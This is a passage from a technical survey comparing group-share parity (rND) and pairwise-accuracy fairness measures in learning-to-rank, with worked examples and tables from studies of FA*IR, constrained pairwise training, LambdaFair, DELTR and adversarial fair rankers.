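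| Classifier | Good borrowers selected | Bad borrowers selected | All applicants selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No better than chance | 0.30 and 0.30 | 0.30 and 0.30 | 0.30 and 0.30 |
| Equal error rates | 0.70 and 0.70 | 0.30 and 0.30 | 0.43 and 0.34 |
| Equal selection rates | 0.70 and 0.70 | 0.10 and 0.26 | 0.30 and 0.30 |

The last classifier accepts the same share of good borrowers in both groups and reaches parity by accepting more of the young workers who won't repay. The survey *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives the general rule that the conflict disappears if only one of the two error rates has to be equal across groups.

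List 3 gets around the conflict differently, by keeping both cross-group accuracies equal and making up part of the difference through the order of people with equal labels. This is possible because the two cross-group accuracies don't fully determine how often group A comes first. A classifier has no such option, because its two error rates and the base rate determine how many people it selects.

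The classifier result still applies to a ranking at any single cut-off. Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness Through Regularization for Learning to Rank*, treat the choice of which items to return for a query as a yes-or-no decision about each item, so the classifier definitions apply unchanged. Suppose the employer interviews the top eight people on List 3. Each group gets four interviews, so there is parity. But all four qualified members of group A get an interview, compared with three of the eight qualified members of group B. None of group A's six unqualified members gets an interview, while one of group B's two does. The error rates differ widely at this cut-off, even though the GPA gap over the whole list is 0.

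The conflict matters in practice because many organisations check only for parity. Bargh and colleagues, who work for the Dutch justice ministry, report that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights asks for a parity check when an authority uses profiling to decide whom to investigate. Bargh and colleagues recommend first comparing the groups' base rates where reliable labels exist, since parity may otherwise produce unequal error rates that nobody measures.

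### Theorems about scores

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) distinguishes three notions of fairness for scores rather than yes-or-no decisions. Independence requires scores to have the same distribution in both groups. Separation requires the same distribution in both groups among people with the favourable label, and also among people without it. Sufficiency is a looser form of calibration. When base rates differ between the groups, a score can satisfy both independence and separation only if it carries no information about the outcome.

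The proof resembles the one for pairs. Each group's score distribution is a mixture of the distributions for its qualified and unqualified members, in proportions set by the group's base rate. Under separation, those two distributions are the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, the overall distributions can match only if qualified and unqualified people have the same distribution of scores.

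Separation is a stronger requirement than a GPA gap of 0. Under separation, the qualified members of both groups have the same distribution of scores, so each group comes first in half of the cross-group pairs of qualified people. The same is true for unqualified people. This is the even split that had to be assumed in the pairwise derivation. A GPA gap of 0 does not guarantee that split, which is why List 3 is possible.

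Vogel and colleagues express pairwise measures as combinations of five basic quantities. One is the difference between the two cross-group accuracies. Two others show which group ranks higher, one among qualified people and the other among unqualified people, and both can be far from zero even when the two accuracies are equal. When Vogel and colleagues trained a model on US income data to close the accuracy gap between women and men, high-earning women scored higher overall than high-earning men, while low-earning men outscored low-earning women. The same pattern occurs in List 3, where group A wins 24 of the 32 pairs of qualified people but only 3 of the 12 pairs of unqualified people.

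Vogel and colleagues also propose a test for whether a condition of this kind is about fairness. If qualified members have the same features in both groups, and unqualified members do too, a fairness condition should hold for every scoring rule, because no rule could distinguish the groups except through qualifications. A GPA gap of 0 passes this test. Applying the algebraic version of the test to pairwise parity leaves the requirement a = b, so parity fails whenever base rates differ. They regard conditions that fail as giving one group an advantage, but the test assumes the labels are correct, so it is less persuasive where the labels reflect past discrimination.

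Smola and Smola's main theorem suggests that adding a third measure wouldn't resolve the conflict. They prove that whenever the data of two groups differ, a model that satisfies every criterion on a finite checklist still violates some other criterion. Unlike the older impossibility results, this holds even when base rates are equal. Adding well-chosen criteria reduces the worst violation that can remain, but never to zero. They define a criterion very broadly, so the violated one may not matter to anyone. In List 3, though, it is easy to find one that would matter to people, such as the unequal treatment of qualified people at the eighth place.

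### Allowing small violations

All these results concern exact equality, which few people insist on in practice. Bell and colleagues argue that a difference of 2%, 5% or even 10% between groups may be acceptable, depending on the use. They allowed small differences in false positive rates, false negative rates and PPV, and found many classifiers that met all three conditions, even when base rates differed moderately. Experiments on five real datasets supported this. Such classifiers were often easier to find when there were fewer places to fill. Parity wasn't one of the three conditions, so these findings don't transfer directly to rND.

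The pairwise formula shows how much room there is for parity. If the GPA gap is 0 and equally labelled pairs split evenly, group A's chance of coming first is:

| Group A's base rate is lower by | Accuracy 0.7 | Accuracy 0.9 | Accuracy 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

If 0.45 counts as close enough to parity, a difference of 0.1 in base rates causes no conflict at any accuracy. With a difference of 0.4, the two measures conflict when accuracy is above 0.625.

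Relaxing the pairwise accuracy requirement helps less. Narasimhan and colleagues suggest letting the accuracies differ by up to, for example, 0.1. For the twenty applicants, accuracies of 0.95 for qualified members of group A and 0.85 for those of group B would raise group A's chance of coming first from 0.34 to 0.37.

If the employer is also free to choose the order among equals, small allowances go much further:

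| List | rND | GPA gap | Cross-group errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-free, with parity everywhere except at the 12th place | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Parity at every cut-off, each group in order of qualification | 0 | 0.083 | 4 |
| List 3 | 0 | 0 | 14 |

The second of these lists is B+, A+, B+, A+, B+, A+, B+, A+, B+, B+, A−, A−, B+, B+, A−, A−, B−, A−, B−, A−. Its only errors are that the two unqualified members of group A in 11th and 12th place rank above two qualified members of group B. Accepting a violation of less than 0.1 on either measure therefore avoids at least ten of List 3's cross-group errors and all its errors within group B.

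Tests on real data also suggest that re-ranking for parity produces a larger Rank Equality gap when a list starts further from parity. In *FARE*, Kuhlman and colleagues re-ranked 1,000 defendants from the COMPAS data and the list of borrowers. For the defendants, one method reduced the average difference in how often each racial group ranked higher from 0.09 to 0.02, but produced an average Rank Equality gap of 0.04. For the borrowers, whose list began much further from parity, the same method produced a gap of 0.27.

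## Optimising directly for one measure

Developers can make a ranking fairer by reordering the finished list or by changing how the ranker learns. Most methods of either kind optimise a single measure, and their designers rarely check the effect on the other. That effect depends largely on whether the original ranker made mistakes that disadvantaged the protected group.

### Guaranteeing a minimum share

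*FA\*IR* (Zehlike et al., 2017) is a re-ranking method that gives the protected group a minimum share of the top i places for every i. The user chooses the minimum, p, which may come from a law or a voluntary commitment. One of the paper's examples is a Spanish rule that women must make up at least 40% of candidates in larger voting districts.

FA\*IR makes an allowance for chance. It works as follows:

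1. For each position i, the program works out how many protected people the top i must contain. It imagines tossing a coin i times, with probability p of heads each time. The minimum is the smallest number such that the coin would give that many heads or fewer more than 10% of the time.
2. It puts the protected candidates in one queue and everyone else in another, both in order of score.
3. It fills the list from the top. If the next place has to go to a protected person to meet the minimum, the program takes the first one in the queue. Otherwise, it takes the candidate with the higher score from the front of the two queues.

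If p is 0.5, the list must include at least one protected person in the top 4, two in the top 7, three in the top 9 and four in the top 12. The first requirement starts at fourth place because four tosses of a fair coin all land tails only 6% of the time, while three tosses all land tails 12.5% of the time.

Zehlike and colleagues applied the test to the German job site XING. A search for copywriters returned one woman in the top ten, in seventh place. With p set to 0.4, the top five must include at least one woman, so the list fails.

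The allowance for chance is large on short lists. List 1 has members of group A in 3rd, 6th, 9th and 12th place, so it passes with p = 0.5, although its rND is 0.50.

To see FA\*IR change a list, suppose the employer's ranker puts all of group B above all of group A, with the qualified members of each group first. With p at 0.5, FA\*IR produces this list:

B+, B+, B+, A+, B+, B+, A+, B+, A+, B+, B+, A+, B−, A−, B−, A−, A−, A−, A−, A−

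The table also shows the result for p = 0.7:

| | rND | Qualified A above unqualified B | Qualified B above unqualified A | GPA gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 1 | 0 of 8 | 48 of 48 | 1 |
| FA\*IR, p = 0.5 | 0.53 | 8 of 8 | 48 of 48 | 0 |
| FA\*IR, p = 0.7 | 0.03 | 8 of 8 | 36 of 48 | 0.25 |

With p at 0.5, the method removes every error without using the labels, because all the original errors were against group A. Raising p to 0.7 brings the list close to parity but creates 12 new errors against group B. So raising p can first reduce the GPA gap and then widen it again.

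A fair list tested at every position can easily fail at least one test by chance. Zehlike and colleagues therefore lower the 10% threshold until a fair list has only a 10% chance of failing any of the tests. With p at 0.5, the threshold falls to about 3% for a list of 40 and 1% for a list of 1,000. They model a fair list with Yang and Stoyanovich's generator, setting its probability f to p. The examples above use the uncorrected 10% threshold.

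FA\*IR never changes the order within a group, so any errors it introduces are against people outside the protected group. Zehlike and colleagues prove that, among lists that keep this order and meet the minimums, FA\*IR produces the one where the largest loss to any individual is smallest. A person's loss is how much better qualified they are than the least qualified person ranked above them.

"FA\*IR: A Fair Top-k Ranking Algorithm" tests the method on the COMPAS data by selecting the 1,000 defendants with the lowest risk scores. Black defendants were 51% of the pool but only 25% of the original top 1,000. With p set to 0.5, FA\*IR raised their share to 46%, and nDCG fell only from 1 to 0.986. But one defendant dropped 319 places, the largest drop in the ranking. Such a drop barely changes nDCG, which depends mostly on the top of the list. The paper doesn't report a pairwise gap.

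A later version of the method gives a reason not to report a GPA gap. In *Fair Top-k Ranking with multiple protected groups*, Zehlike, Sühr and colleagues (2022) assume that bias affects each group's scores differently, so scores can't be compared across groups. If that is right, the GPA gap is also meaningless when the labels are biased in the same way, because it depends on knowing which member of a cross-group pair is better.

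The later version also deals with a side effect of protecting one group at a time. In one example, an older Black applicant for credit ranks ninth out of ten and a young white applicant ranks tenth. Running the original FA\*IR to protect young white people moves the young applicant up to seventh and the older Black applicant down to tenth. The later version instead sets a minimum for each group and replaces the coin with a many-sided die.

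### Training for equal pairwise accuracy

Narasimhan and colleagues build the pairwise condition into training. They maximise the ranker's AUC while keeping its GPA gap within a chosen limit, usually 0.01.

Rankers usually learn by gradient, meaning that the program repeatedly makes small changes to the model in whichever direction improves its score. But a small change usually leaves the order of every pair as it was, so the GPA gap stays the same and gives the program no direction to follow. Narasimhan and colleagues solve this by setting up a game between two players, which are both parts of the training program:

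1. The first player adjusts the ranker to raise AUC and reduce the gap. It uses smooth substitutes for both, which depend on how far apart the two scores in each pair are.
2. The second player counts the pairs that are actually in the right order and computes the true gap. If the gap is above the limit, it increases the penalty that the first player pays for the gap. Otherwise, it lowers the penalty.
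3. The players repeat these steps 2,500 times. The program saves 100 versions of the ranker along the way and selects a few of them.

The final ranker uses one of the selected versions, chosen at random, each time it ranks. The theory guarantees a small gap only on average over these choices and under certain assumptions, so an individual list can still have a large gap. A variant called robust optimisation maximises the lowest value among the cross-group accuracies and AUC, without setting a limit on the gap.

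### The comparison with other methods

Narasimhan and colleagues compared their method with several others, including re-ranking to meet either of Singh and Joachims's two relevance-based constraints. They used half of each dataset for training, a quarter for tuning and a quarter for testing.

One dataset was simulated, with 5,000 queries of 11 candidates each. Each query had one relevant candidate, and every candidate had a 10% chance of belonging to the minority group. The other dataset, from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), had 48 topics with 200 candidates each. The task was to rank experts first, based on their emails, and the groups were men and women.

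| Method | Simulated: AUC | Simulated: GPA gap | W3C: AUC | W3C: GPA gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.92 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| Singh and Joachims, impact constraint | 0.88 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.85 |
| Singh and Joachims, treatment constraint | 0.84 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Kallus and Zhou, adjusted scores | 0.91 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Beutel and co-workers, penalty in training | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
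| Pairwise constraint | 0.86 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Robust optimisation | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.14 |

On the simulated data, the unconstrained ranker correctly ordered 98% of the pairs where the majority candidate was better, but only 71% of those where the minority candidate was better. The pairwise constraint almost removed this gap, partly by making the ranker less accurate for the majority, and lowered AUC by 0.06. Labels in the simulation don't depend on group, so the two groups have the same base rate, which removes the main source of conflict with parity.

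In the W3C data, the unconstrained ranker treated being a woman as a strong sign of expertise. It put female experts above male non-experts 99% of the time, but male experts above female non-experts only 3% of the time. The pairwise constraint reduced the gap from 0.96 to 0.10 and slightly raised AUC, which Narasimhan and colleagues attribute to less overfitting. However, the gap on the test data was still ten times the limit set in training, and the ranker remained only slightly better than guessing.

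The W3C results provide little evidence about re-ranking for exposure. The impact constraint was impossible to satisfy for most topics, so Narasimhan and colleagues had to loosen it, for some topics by a large amount. Neither of Singh and Joachims's constraints is equivalent to rND, since both use relevance labels. The comparison also reports no measure of disparate impact for any ranker. It therefore shows that pairwise training reduces pairwise gaps better than re-ranking for exposure does, but not how pairwise training affects a group's share of the top positions.

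On another of the datasets, Narasimhan and colleagues trained a ranker to put toxic Wikipedia comments first, treating comments that contained the word "gay" as one group. Of these, 55% were toxic, compared with 9% of the rest. The constraint cut the GPA gap from 0.10 to 0.01 and lowered AUC only from 0.97 to 0.96. If both cross-group accuracies were about 0.96, and each group ranked higher in half of the cross-group pairs with the same label, the pairwise formula gives a probability of roughly 71% that a comment with the word would rank above one without it. A moderator working down the list would still see a disproportionate number of these comments near the top.

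The constraint reduced AUC much more in a test that ranked US communities by crime, with the Black share of the population as the protected characteristic. It narrowed the gap from 0.18 to 0.04, but AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.81.

The results also depend on what the program optimises. In a further test on the simulated data, Narasimhan and colleagues required equal accuracy within groups as well as across them. Constrained training achieved this by lowering most of the accuracies to between 0.74 and 0.80, and its AUC was 0.75. Robust optimisation had the same largest gap, 0.05, but an AUC of 0.89.

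### Changing the weight of training pairs

*A Pre-processing Method for Fairness in Ranking* (Sonoda, 2021) reweights the training pairs without changing the ranking algorithm. The method assumes that the recorded order of some pairs is a biased version of a true order. It starts with equal weights, trains a ranker and measures the unfairness. It then raises the weight of pairs in which the disadvantaged group's member has the better label, lowers the weight of pairs in which the other group's member does, and trains a new ranker. The process repeats 10 to 50 times.

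A coefficient λ controls the weights. When λ is 0, both kinds of cross-group pair have a weight of 0.5. When λ is 1, pairs in which the disadvantaged group's member is better have a weight of e/(e + 1) ≈ 0.73, and the others have a weight of 0.27. Under the assumption about how the bias arose, Sonoda proves that the right weights make training on the biased labels equivalent to training on the true ones, though with a different mix of pairs.

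The method can target either pairwise parity or equal pairwise accuracy. Parity requires no labels, but accuracy depends on the true order, which Sonoda has to replace with the recorded order. This weakens the case for using the method to equalise accuracy, because the method assumes that the recorded order is biased.

Sonoda tested the method on the W3C, engineering student and web page data, and reported both parity and pairwise accuracy. The method was often the fairest of the five compared. But each chart shows every method's best result on one measure, so it isn't clear whether a ranker that did well on parity also did well on pairwise accuracy. Doubling the coefficients the method chose gave the lowest AUC and poor fairness, probably because it pushed too many irrelevant items to the top.

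### Training for rND

rND is hard to optimise by gradient for the same reason as the GPA gap. It depends on positions, so it stays constant while scores change slightly and then jumps when two items swap places across a cut-off. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness*, avoid this problem by using a different measure. They calculate each item's exposure directly from its score instead of its position, so that exposure changes smoothly, and penalise differences between the groups' average exposure in the top K.

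Marcuzzi, Lucchese and Orlando, in *LambdaFair for Fair and Effective Ranking*, keep rND and adapt LambdaMART, a widely used ranker built from decision trees. For each pair in which item i should be above item j, LambdaMART pushes their scores apart with a force of:

σ / (1 + e^(σ(sᵢ − sⱼ))) × |ΔZ|

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the current scores and σ is a constant. The first part is large when the pair is in the wrong order and shrinks as item i moves further ahead of item j. ΔZ is how much the chosen measure would change if the two items swapped places. Together they give the program a direction for adjusting the scores, even though the measure itself has no useful gradient.

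In List 1, for example, swapping the member of group B in fourth place with the member of group A in sixth would lower rND from 0.50 to 0.27, so ΔZ is 0.23.

Another difficulty is that rND has no fixed order for the items in a pair, whereas nDCG uses their labels to determine which should come first. Marcuzzi and colleagues give an example of six documents with cut-offs every three places, where the two protected documents come last and only one of them is relevant. Moving either one into the top three has the same effect on rND. But if the program selects the irrelevant one while the nDCG part of training promotes the relevant one, both end up in the top three and the list is unfair again.

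LambdaFair therefore has three ways of deciding which items to promote. ΔrND compares the rND of the list before and after swapping each pair, and favours the order with the lower rND. The other two build a target list. rND+ finds the lists with the lowest possible rND and picks the one with the best nDCG. NDCG+ finds the lists with the best possible nDCG and picks the one with the lowest rND, so it never puts a less relevant item above a more relevant one. In each case, LambdaFair adds the forces for rND to the usual ones for nDCG, with an adjustable weight.

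For the twenty applicants, the targets would be two lists compared earlier. The rND+ target has an rND of 0 and a GPA gap of 0.083, while the NDCG+ target has no errors and an rND of 0.09. A trained ranker may miss either target, but neither target requires a large pairwise gap.

Marcuzzi and colleagues tested LambdaFair on German credit records, Connecticut mortgage applications and web search results. They compared it with ordinary LambdaMART and with Group-Fair-PL, which learns from lists that represent the groups proportionally. These are the results for the top 15 places, with cut-offs every five:

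| Method | Credit, by age: nDCG | rND | Mortgages, by sex: nDCG | rND | Web pages: nDCG | rND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMART | 1.000 | 0.292 | 0.961 | 0.192 | 0.550 | 0.265 |
| LambdaFair, NDCG+ | 1.000 | 0.220 | 0.955 | 0.190 | 0.549 | 0.253 |
| LambdaFair, ΔrND | 0.998 | 0.210 | 0.955 | 0.191 | 0.544 | 0.233 |
| LambdaFair, rND+ | 0.994 | 0.204 | 0.955 | 0.189 | 0.544 | 0.246 |
| Group-Fair-PL | 0.908 | 0.205 | 0.884 | 0.190 | 0.488 | 0.241 |

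LambdaFair was about as fair as Group-Fair-PL but had much better nDCG. It also trained much faster, taking 18 minutes on the web pages, while Group-Fair-PL took 21 hours.

The mortgage results are less informative than they look, because ordinary LambdaMART left little unfairness for LambdaFair to remove. Each list contains 50 applicants, about a third of them women, and LambdaMART's rND was already about 0.19, the level expected if such a list were shuffled. Women were 33% of the applicants and 31% of those approved, so the base rates hardly differed.

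Marcuzzi and colleagues don't measure pairwise errors, but the GPA gap can be partly worked out from their credit results. Each list has ten creditworthy people out of 50, so an nDCG of 1 means that those ten fill the first ten places and no pair is in the wrong order. LambdaMART and NDCG+ both reach this score, so both have a GPA gap of practically 0. NDCG+ reduced rND from 0.292 to 0.220 only by reordering people with the same label. The results don't show which group was affected by the few errors that rND+ introduced.

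Perfect scores are also unusual for credit data. The researchers drew all 100,000 lists from the same 1,000 people, so the ranker may have been trained on many of the people in the test lists. It would probably make mistakes with new applicants, and these could affect one group more than the other.

### Effects on the other measure

The clearest test of re-ranking comes from Fabris and colleagues, who applied FA\*IR to a list of US startup founders who had raised Series A funding, an early round of venture capital. The founders were ranked by how much money they had raised, and men outnumbered women nine to one. The researchers set p to 0.5 for the top k places, varying k from 0 to 100.

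Women's exposure rose considerably, but DIPS, the pairwise measure that gives more weight to errors near the top, stayed well below 0.1. Once k reached 20, the first twenty places, which accounted for more than 80% of all exposure, contained ten women, all among the best-funded 10% of founders. Few men were wrongly ranked below these women, because most men had raised less money.

The Rank Equality gap, which weights errors equally at all positions, grew faster and faster as k increased. Each additional woman had raised less money than the one before, so she was promoted over a larger number of better-funded men. The experiment also differs from optimising rND, because women were only a tenth of the list and rND would count giving them half of the top places as a move away from parity.

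Fabris and colleagues note that promoting women without regard to funding would have produced a high DIPS. They didn't test this on the founders, but comparing Lists 2 and 4 illustrates the effect. Both lists reach parity, but List 4 does so by promoting unqualified members of group A and has five times as many cross-group errors as List 2.

But promoting the best members of a group isn't always enough. Although the 20 promoted items in Fabris and colleagues' simulation were also the best in their group, DIPS was still high because most of the other group was more relevant than they were. The founders' result depended on having enough highly funded women to fill the top places.

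*Fair Pairs* (2024) reports a less favourable result for FA\*IR, which increased the difference in errors between groups. The study simulates people comparing candidates two at a time, reconstructs a ranking from their answers, and measures the groups' exposure and the difference in errors. Another method, Fairness-Aware PageRank, consistently improved the disadvantaged group's exposure and could also reduce the difference in errors. The error measure is not GPA, but the results are further evidence that the effect depends on the method as well as the data.

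There is less evidence about the opposite case, where researchers train a ranker for equal pairwise accuracy and then measure exposure. Beutel and colleagues trained their recommender with a penalty for score differences that correlated with group. According to *Fairness in Ranking*, this reduced the gap in cross-group accuracy and gave the protected group more exposure. The system had been ranking that group's items too low, so correcting the errors moved them up. In the W3C data, the unconstrained ranker favoured women, so correcting the errors must have moved women down relative to men.

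Few studies, even among recent work, optimise one kind of measure and report the other. Zhang and colleagues tested their method on film recommendations, with groups such as horror films and all other films, and reported only nDCG and exposure. They argue that pairwise measures often ignore the extra attention that top positions receive. Pelegrina and Pelissari discuss pairwise fairness but calculate only measures based on group shares. *Fair Interpretable Representation Learning with Correction Vectors* reports both rND and GPA, but its rankers are designed to remove information about group membership rather than to optimise either measure.

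## Removing group information from the ranker

Cerrato and colleagues try to remove information about group membership from their ranker, so that it has no basis for treating the groups differently. They don't train it to meet a fairness measure, and they use rND and the GPA gap only to choose settings and judge results.

Leaving group membership out of the data isn't enough, because other features can reveal it. In the US, for example, a person's ZIP code is a strong clue to their ethnicity.

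### Gradient reversal

The ranker is a neural network, a program that passes numbers through several layers of calculation. It compares two people at a time:

1. The first layers turn each person's features into a new list of numbers, called a representation. Both people go through identical layers.
2. The ranking output takes the difference between the two representations and estimates who should rank higher. Swapping the two people flips the sign of the output, so the comparisons always fit together into one consistent order.
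3. A second network tries to predict each person's group from their representation.

Training adjusts the second network to reduce its errors, so it gets better at recognising groups. But the program reverses the sign of that network's gradient before passing it back to the first layers, so they change in the direction that makes groups harder to recognise. This technique, called gradient reversal, comes from research on adapting a program trained on one kind of data to work on another.

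The loss, which training tries to reduce, is:

L = (Δy − o)² + γ × (B₁ + B₂)

Δy is the difference between the two people's labels, o is the ranking output, and B₁ and B₂ are the second network's errors for the two people. For a member of group A, the error is −ln p, where p is the second network's estimated probability that the person belongs to group A. The error is 0.11 if p is 0.9 and 0.69 if p is 0.5. The trade-off weight γ sets how much the group errors count relative to the ranking error. Cerrato and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 100.

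They call this ranker the Fair Adversarial DirectRanker (AdvDR). In another version, the Fair Flipped DirectRanker, the extra output predicts the difference in group between the two people. They also tested a combination of the two and versions that mix random noise into the first layer.

If the erasure worked completely, scores would have the same distribution in both groups. Each group would then hold roughly its share of the places at every cut-off, so rND would be close to 0, but the GPA gap might not be, as List 2 shows. Complete erasure guarantees equal pairwise accuracy only under extra conditions, such as equal base rates and equally informative features.

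Erasure can also make the ranker less accurate. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) proves that when the test data resemble the training data, removing group information that ordinary training would have used harms performance.

### DELTR

The main comparison ranker is DELTR, from *Reducing Disparate Exposure in Ranking* by Zehlike, Diehn and Castillo (2018). It adds a penalty for unequal exposure to an ordinary ranking loss. DELTR first turns the scores s into each person's chance of coming first:

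P(i comes first) = e^(sᵢ) / Σ e^(sⱼ)

A group's exposure is the average of these chances over its members. The penalty, which DELTR multiplies by a weight γ, is:

U = max(0, exposure of B − exposure of A)²

Suppose two members of group B score 2 and 1, and two members of group A score 1 and 0. Their chances of coming first are 0.53, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.07. The average is 0.37 for group B and 0.13 for group A, so the penalty is about 0.05. In a long list, everyone's chance of coming first is tiny and so is the penalty, so the weights have to be very large, such as 20,000 and 200,000 for lists of 200 people.

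DELTR's penalty differs from rND in two ways. It is 0 whenever the protected group has at least as much exposure as the other group, so DELTR behaves like an ordinary ranker in those cases, as *FairSearch* (2019) notes. It also depends only on each item's chance of being ranked first. Dinh, Kotary and Fioretto (2024) argue in *Learning Fair Ranking Policies via Differentiable Optimization of Ordered Weighted Averages* that this is why DELTR does poorly on exposure over the whole list.

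Zehlike and colleagues tested DELTR on the W3C expert data after reordering the training lists so that men came before equally expert women. An ordinary ranker put all the women at the bottom. DELTR with the larger weight gave women more exposure and found more of the true experts. In data on engineering students, where women had lower grades on average, giving women more exposure made the ranking less accurate.

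### The 2020 tests

Cerrato and colleagues compared their rankers with DELTR, with a classifier trained by gradient reversal (AdvCls), and with their own ranker without any fairness mechanism. They used four datasets:

| Dataset | Label | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | Men and women |
| COMPAS | Risk score | Race |
| Law Students, a 10% sample | Academic performance | Gender, and separately race |
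| Wikipedia comments | Toxic or not | With and without the word "gay" |

They trained on 60% of each dataset, chose settings on another 20% using a score that weighted relevance and fairness equally, and tested on the remaining 20%.

On Adult, AdvDR was as fair as DELTR and had slightly better nDCG. On COMPAS, it was about as fair as the best comparison rankers and again had better nDCG. The combined version did best on the law data by gender, and AdvDR with noise produced the fairest rankings by race. No single ranker beat all the comparison methods on both relevance and fairness.

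Cerrato and colleagues emphasise that their rankers did well on both fairness measures without optimising either directly. But choosing settings by a measure optimises for it indirectly. Their published grid contains nearly 8,000 combinations of settings for AdvDR, so one could easily score well by chance.

On the Wikipedia comments, constrained pairwise training achieved a better balance between AUC and the GPA gap, with the advantage that it is designed to reduce the gap directly. The comparison isn't entirely even, because Cerrato and colleagues took the constrained method's results from its original publication, processed the text differently and tried fewer settings than on their other datasets.

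### When the measures order the rankers differently

*Fair Group-Shared Representations with Normalizing Flows* introduces another method, FairNF. A normalizing flow is a neural network that can run in reverse. FairNF trains one flow on everyone's data and another on the data of a single reference group. It then runs each person's data forwards through the first flow and backwards through the second, so that everyone's data resemble the reference group's.

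The paper compares FairNF with three earlier methods. The Banks dataset concerns which clients will open a term deposit, and its protected group is people under 25 or over 65. Higher is better in every column:

| Dataset | Ranker | 1 − rND | 1 − GPA gap | nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | FairNF | 0.838 ± 0.059 | 0.934 ± 0.030 | 0.474 ± 0.115 |
| COMPAS | AdvDR | 0.864 ± 0.061 | 0.911 ± 0.047 | 0.424 ± 0.033 |
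| COMPAS | AdvCls | 0.823 ± 0.057 | 0.917 ± 0.032 | 0.542 ± 0.055 |
| COMPAS | DELTR | 0.825 ± 0.072 | 0.926 ± 0.007 | 0.438 ± 0.202 |
| Adult | FairNF | 0.922 ± 0.009 | 0.929 ± 0.025 | 0.460 ± 0.054 |
| Adult | AdvDR | 0.884 ± 0.036 | 0.975 ± 0.016 | 0.647 ± 0.087 |
| Adult | AdvCls | 0.929 ± 0.007 | 0.901 ± 0.021 | 0.629 ± 0.008 |
| Adult | DELTR | 0.744 ± 0.087 | 0.742 ± 0.048 | 0.142 ± 0.119 |
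| Banks | FairNF | 0.859 ± 0.017 | 0.892 ± 0.016 | 0.519 ± 0.011 |
| Banks | AdvDR | 0.778 ± 0.106 | 0.735 ± 0.036 | 0.521 ± 0.086 |
| Banks | AdvCls | 0.918 ± 0.051 | 0.972 ± 0.026 | 0.198 ± 0.176 |
| Banks | DELTR | 0.823 ± 0.057 | 0.917 ± 0.032 | 0.542 ± 0.055 |

On COMPAS, AdvDR is the best of the four by rND and the worst by GPA. But the error ranges all overlap on both measures, so these results don't show that any of them is fairer than the others.

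On Adult, AdvCls is best by rND and AdvDR is best by GPA. AdvDR's GPA range is 0.959 to 0.991, well above AdvCls's range of 0.880 to 0.922. The rND ranges are barely separate, with AdvCls's starting at 0.922 and AdvDR's ending at 0.920. This is the only reversal in the table where the error ranges don't overlap on either measure, and it is based on only three test folds (separate portions of the data). DELTR is clearly the worst on Adult by both measures.

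The rows for AdvCls on COMPAS and DELTR on Banks are identical in all six numbers. This is probably a copying error, and the table doesn't show which row is correct. Without the AdvCls row, AdvDR would still be first by rND and last by GPA on COMPAS.

### Choosing settings by a sum

Stronger evidence of a conflict comes from *Fair Interpretable Representation Learning with Correction Vectors*. The paper modifies existing methods so that people can see how those methods change each feature. The network's first layers produce a correction for each feature, and the program adds it to the original value. In the law-school data, for example, the average admission test score was 37.7 for the privileged group and 28.9 for the unprivileged group. The interpretable version of AdvDR changed these averages to 33.1 and 30.9, which removed 75% of the difference. FairNF overshot, raising them to 39.9 and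 50.6, so the unprivileged group had the higher average.

The researchers compared each interpretable model with its original version on 15 held-out folds, using a significance test that corrects for the overlap between the folds' training data. The only significant differences in fairness were for AdvDR on the law-school data with groups defined by race, where the interpretable version was better on group-dependent pairwise accuracy (GPA) and worse on rND.

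They suspect the cause was that they chose the settings with the highest sum of 1 − rND and 1 − GPA. Elsewhere, the paper describes a search that maximised 1 − rND alone. If they used that search here, their explanation fails, because the search did not reward a better GPA.

Two invented models show how a sum can hide such a trade:

| | 1 − rND | 1 − GPA gap | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
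| Model 1 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 1.71 | 0.72 |
| Model 2 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.70 | 0.85 |

The sum favours Model 1, although its GPA gap is 0.28, nearly twice that of Model 2. Comparing the models by their lowest score would favour Model 2, as would setting a separate minimum for each measure, such as 0.80.

The choice of rule would also matter for the Adult results. AdvDR has the highest sum (1.859, compared with 1.851 for FairNF), but FairNF has the highest minimum (0.922, compared with 0.884 for AdvDR).

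Narasimhan and colleagues use a minimum in their robust optimisation, but only of accuracies. Taking the minimum of 1 − rND and 1 − GPA assumes that 0.85 is equally good on both scales, which it may not be. Setting a separate limit on each measure avoids this assumption, but there may be no model that meets them all. Dinh and colleagues describe a similar problem with penalties that add up unfairness over several groups, since the total can fall while one group diverges further from the rest.

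### Why weak rankers look fair

A random order favours neither group, whatever the base rates, so its rND and GPA gap are above 0 only by chance, which has little effect on long lists. For a shuffled list of 1,000 people, with two groups of equal size and cut-offs every ten places, rND averages about 0.06, so 1 − rND averages about 0.94. If the groups have the same base rates as the twenty applicants, the GPA gap averages about 0.03, so 1 − GPA averages about 0.97. No ranker in the flow paper's table reaches 0.94 on 1 − rND, and only two reach 0.97 on 1 − GPA. The comparison is rough because the real datasets have different sizes and proportions.

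One of those two is AdvCls on Banks, which is the fairest ranker on that dataset by both measures but has an nDCG of only 0.198. The search for settings optimized only for fairness, so it could select a ranker that was nearly useless.

Cerrato and colleagues warn about this problem in the 2020 paper, and their results illustrate it. They trained new rankers on the representations from each trained model. For the Wikipedia comments, three of these rankers scored between 0.90 and 0.94 on 1 − rND, with an nDCG between 0.04 and 0.08. A shuffled list would have an nDCG of about 0.09 or more, because at least 9% of the comments are toxic. For the law data by gender, the highest 1 − rND, 0.97, came from the representations of the model with no fairness mechanism.

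### Whether the information is gone

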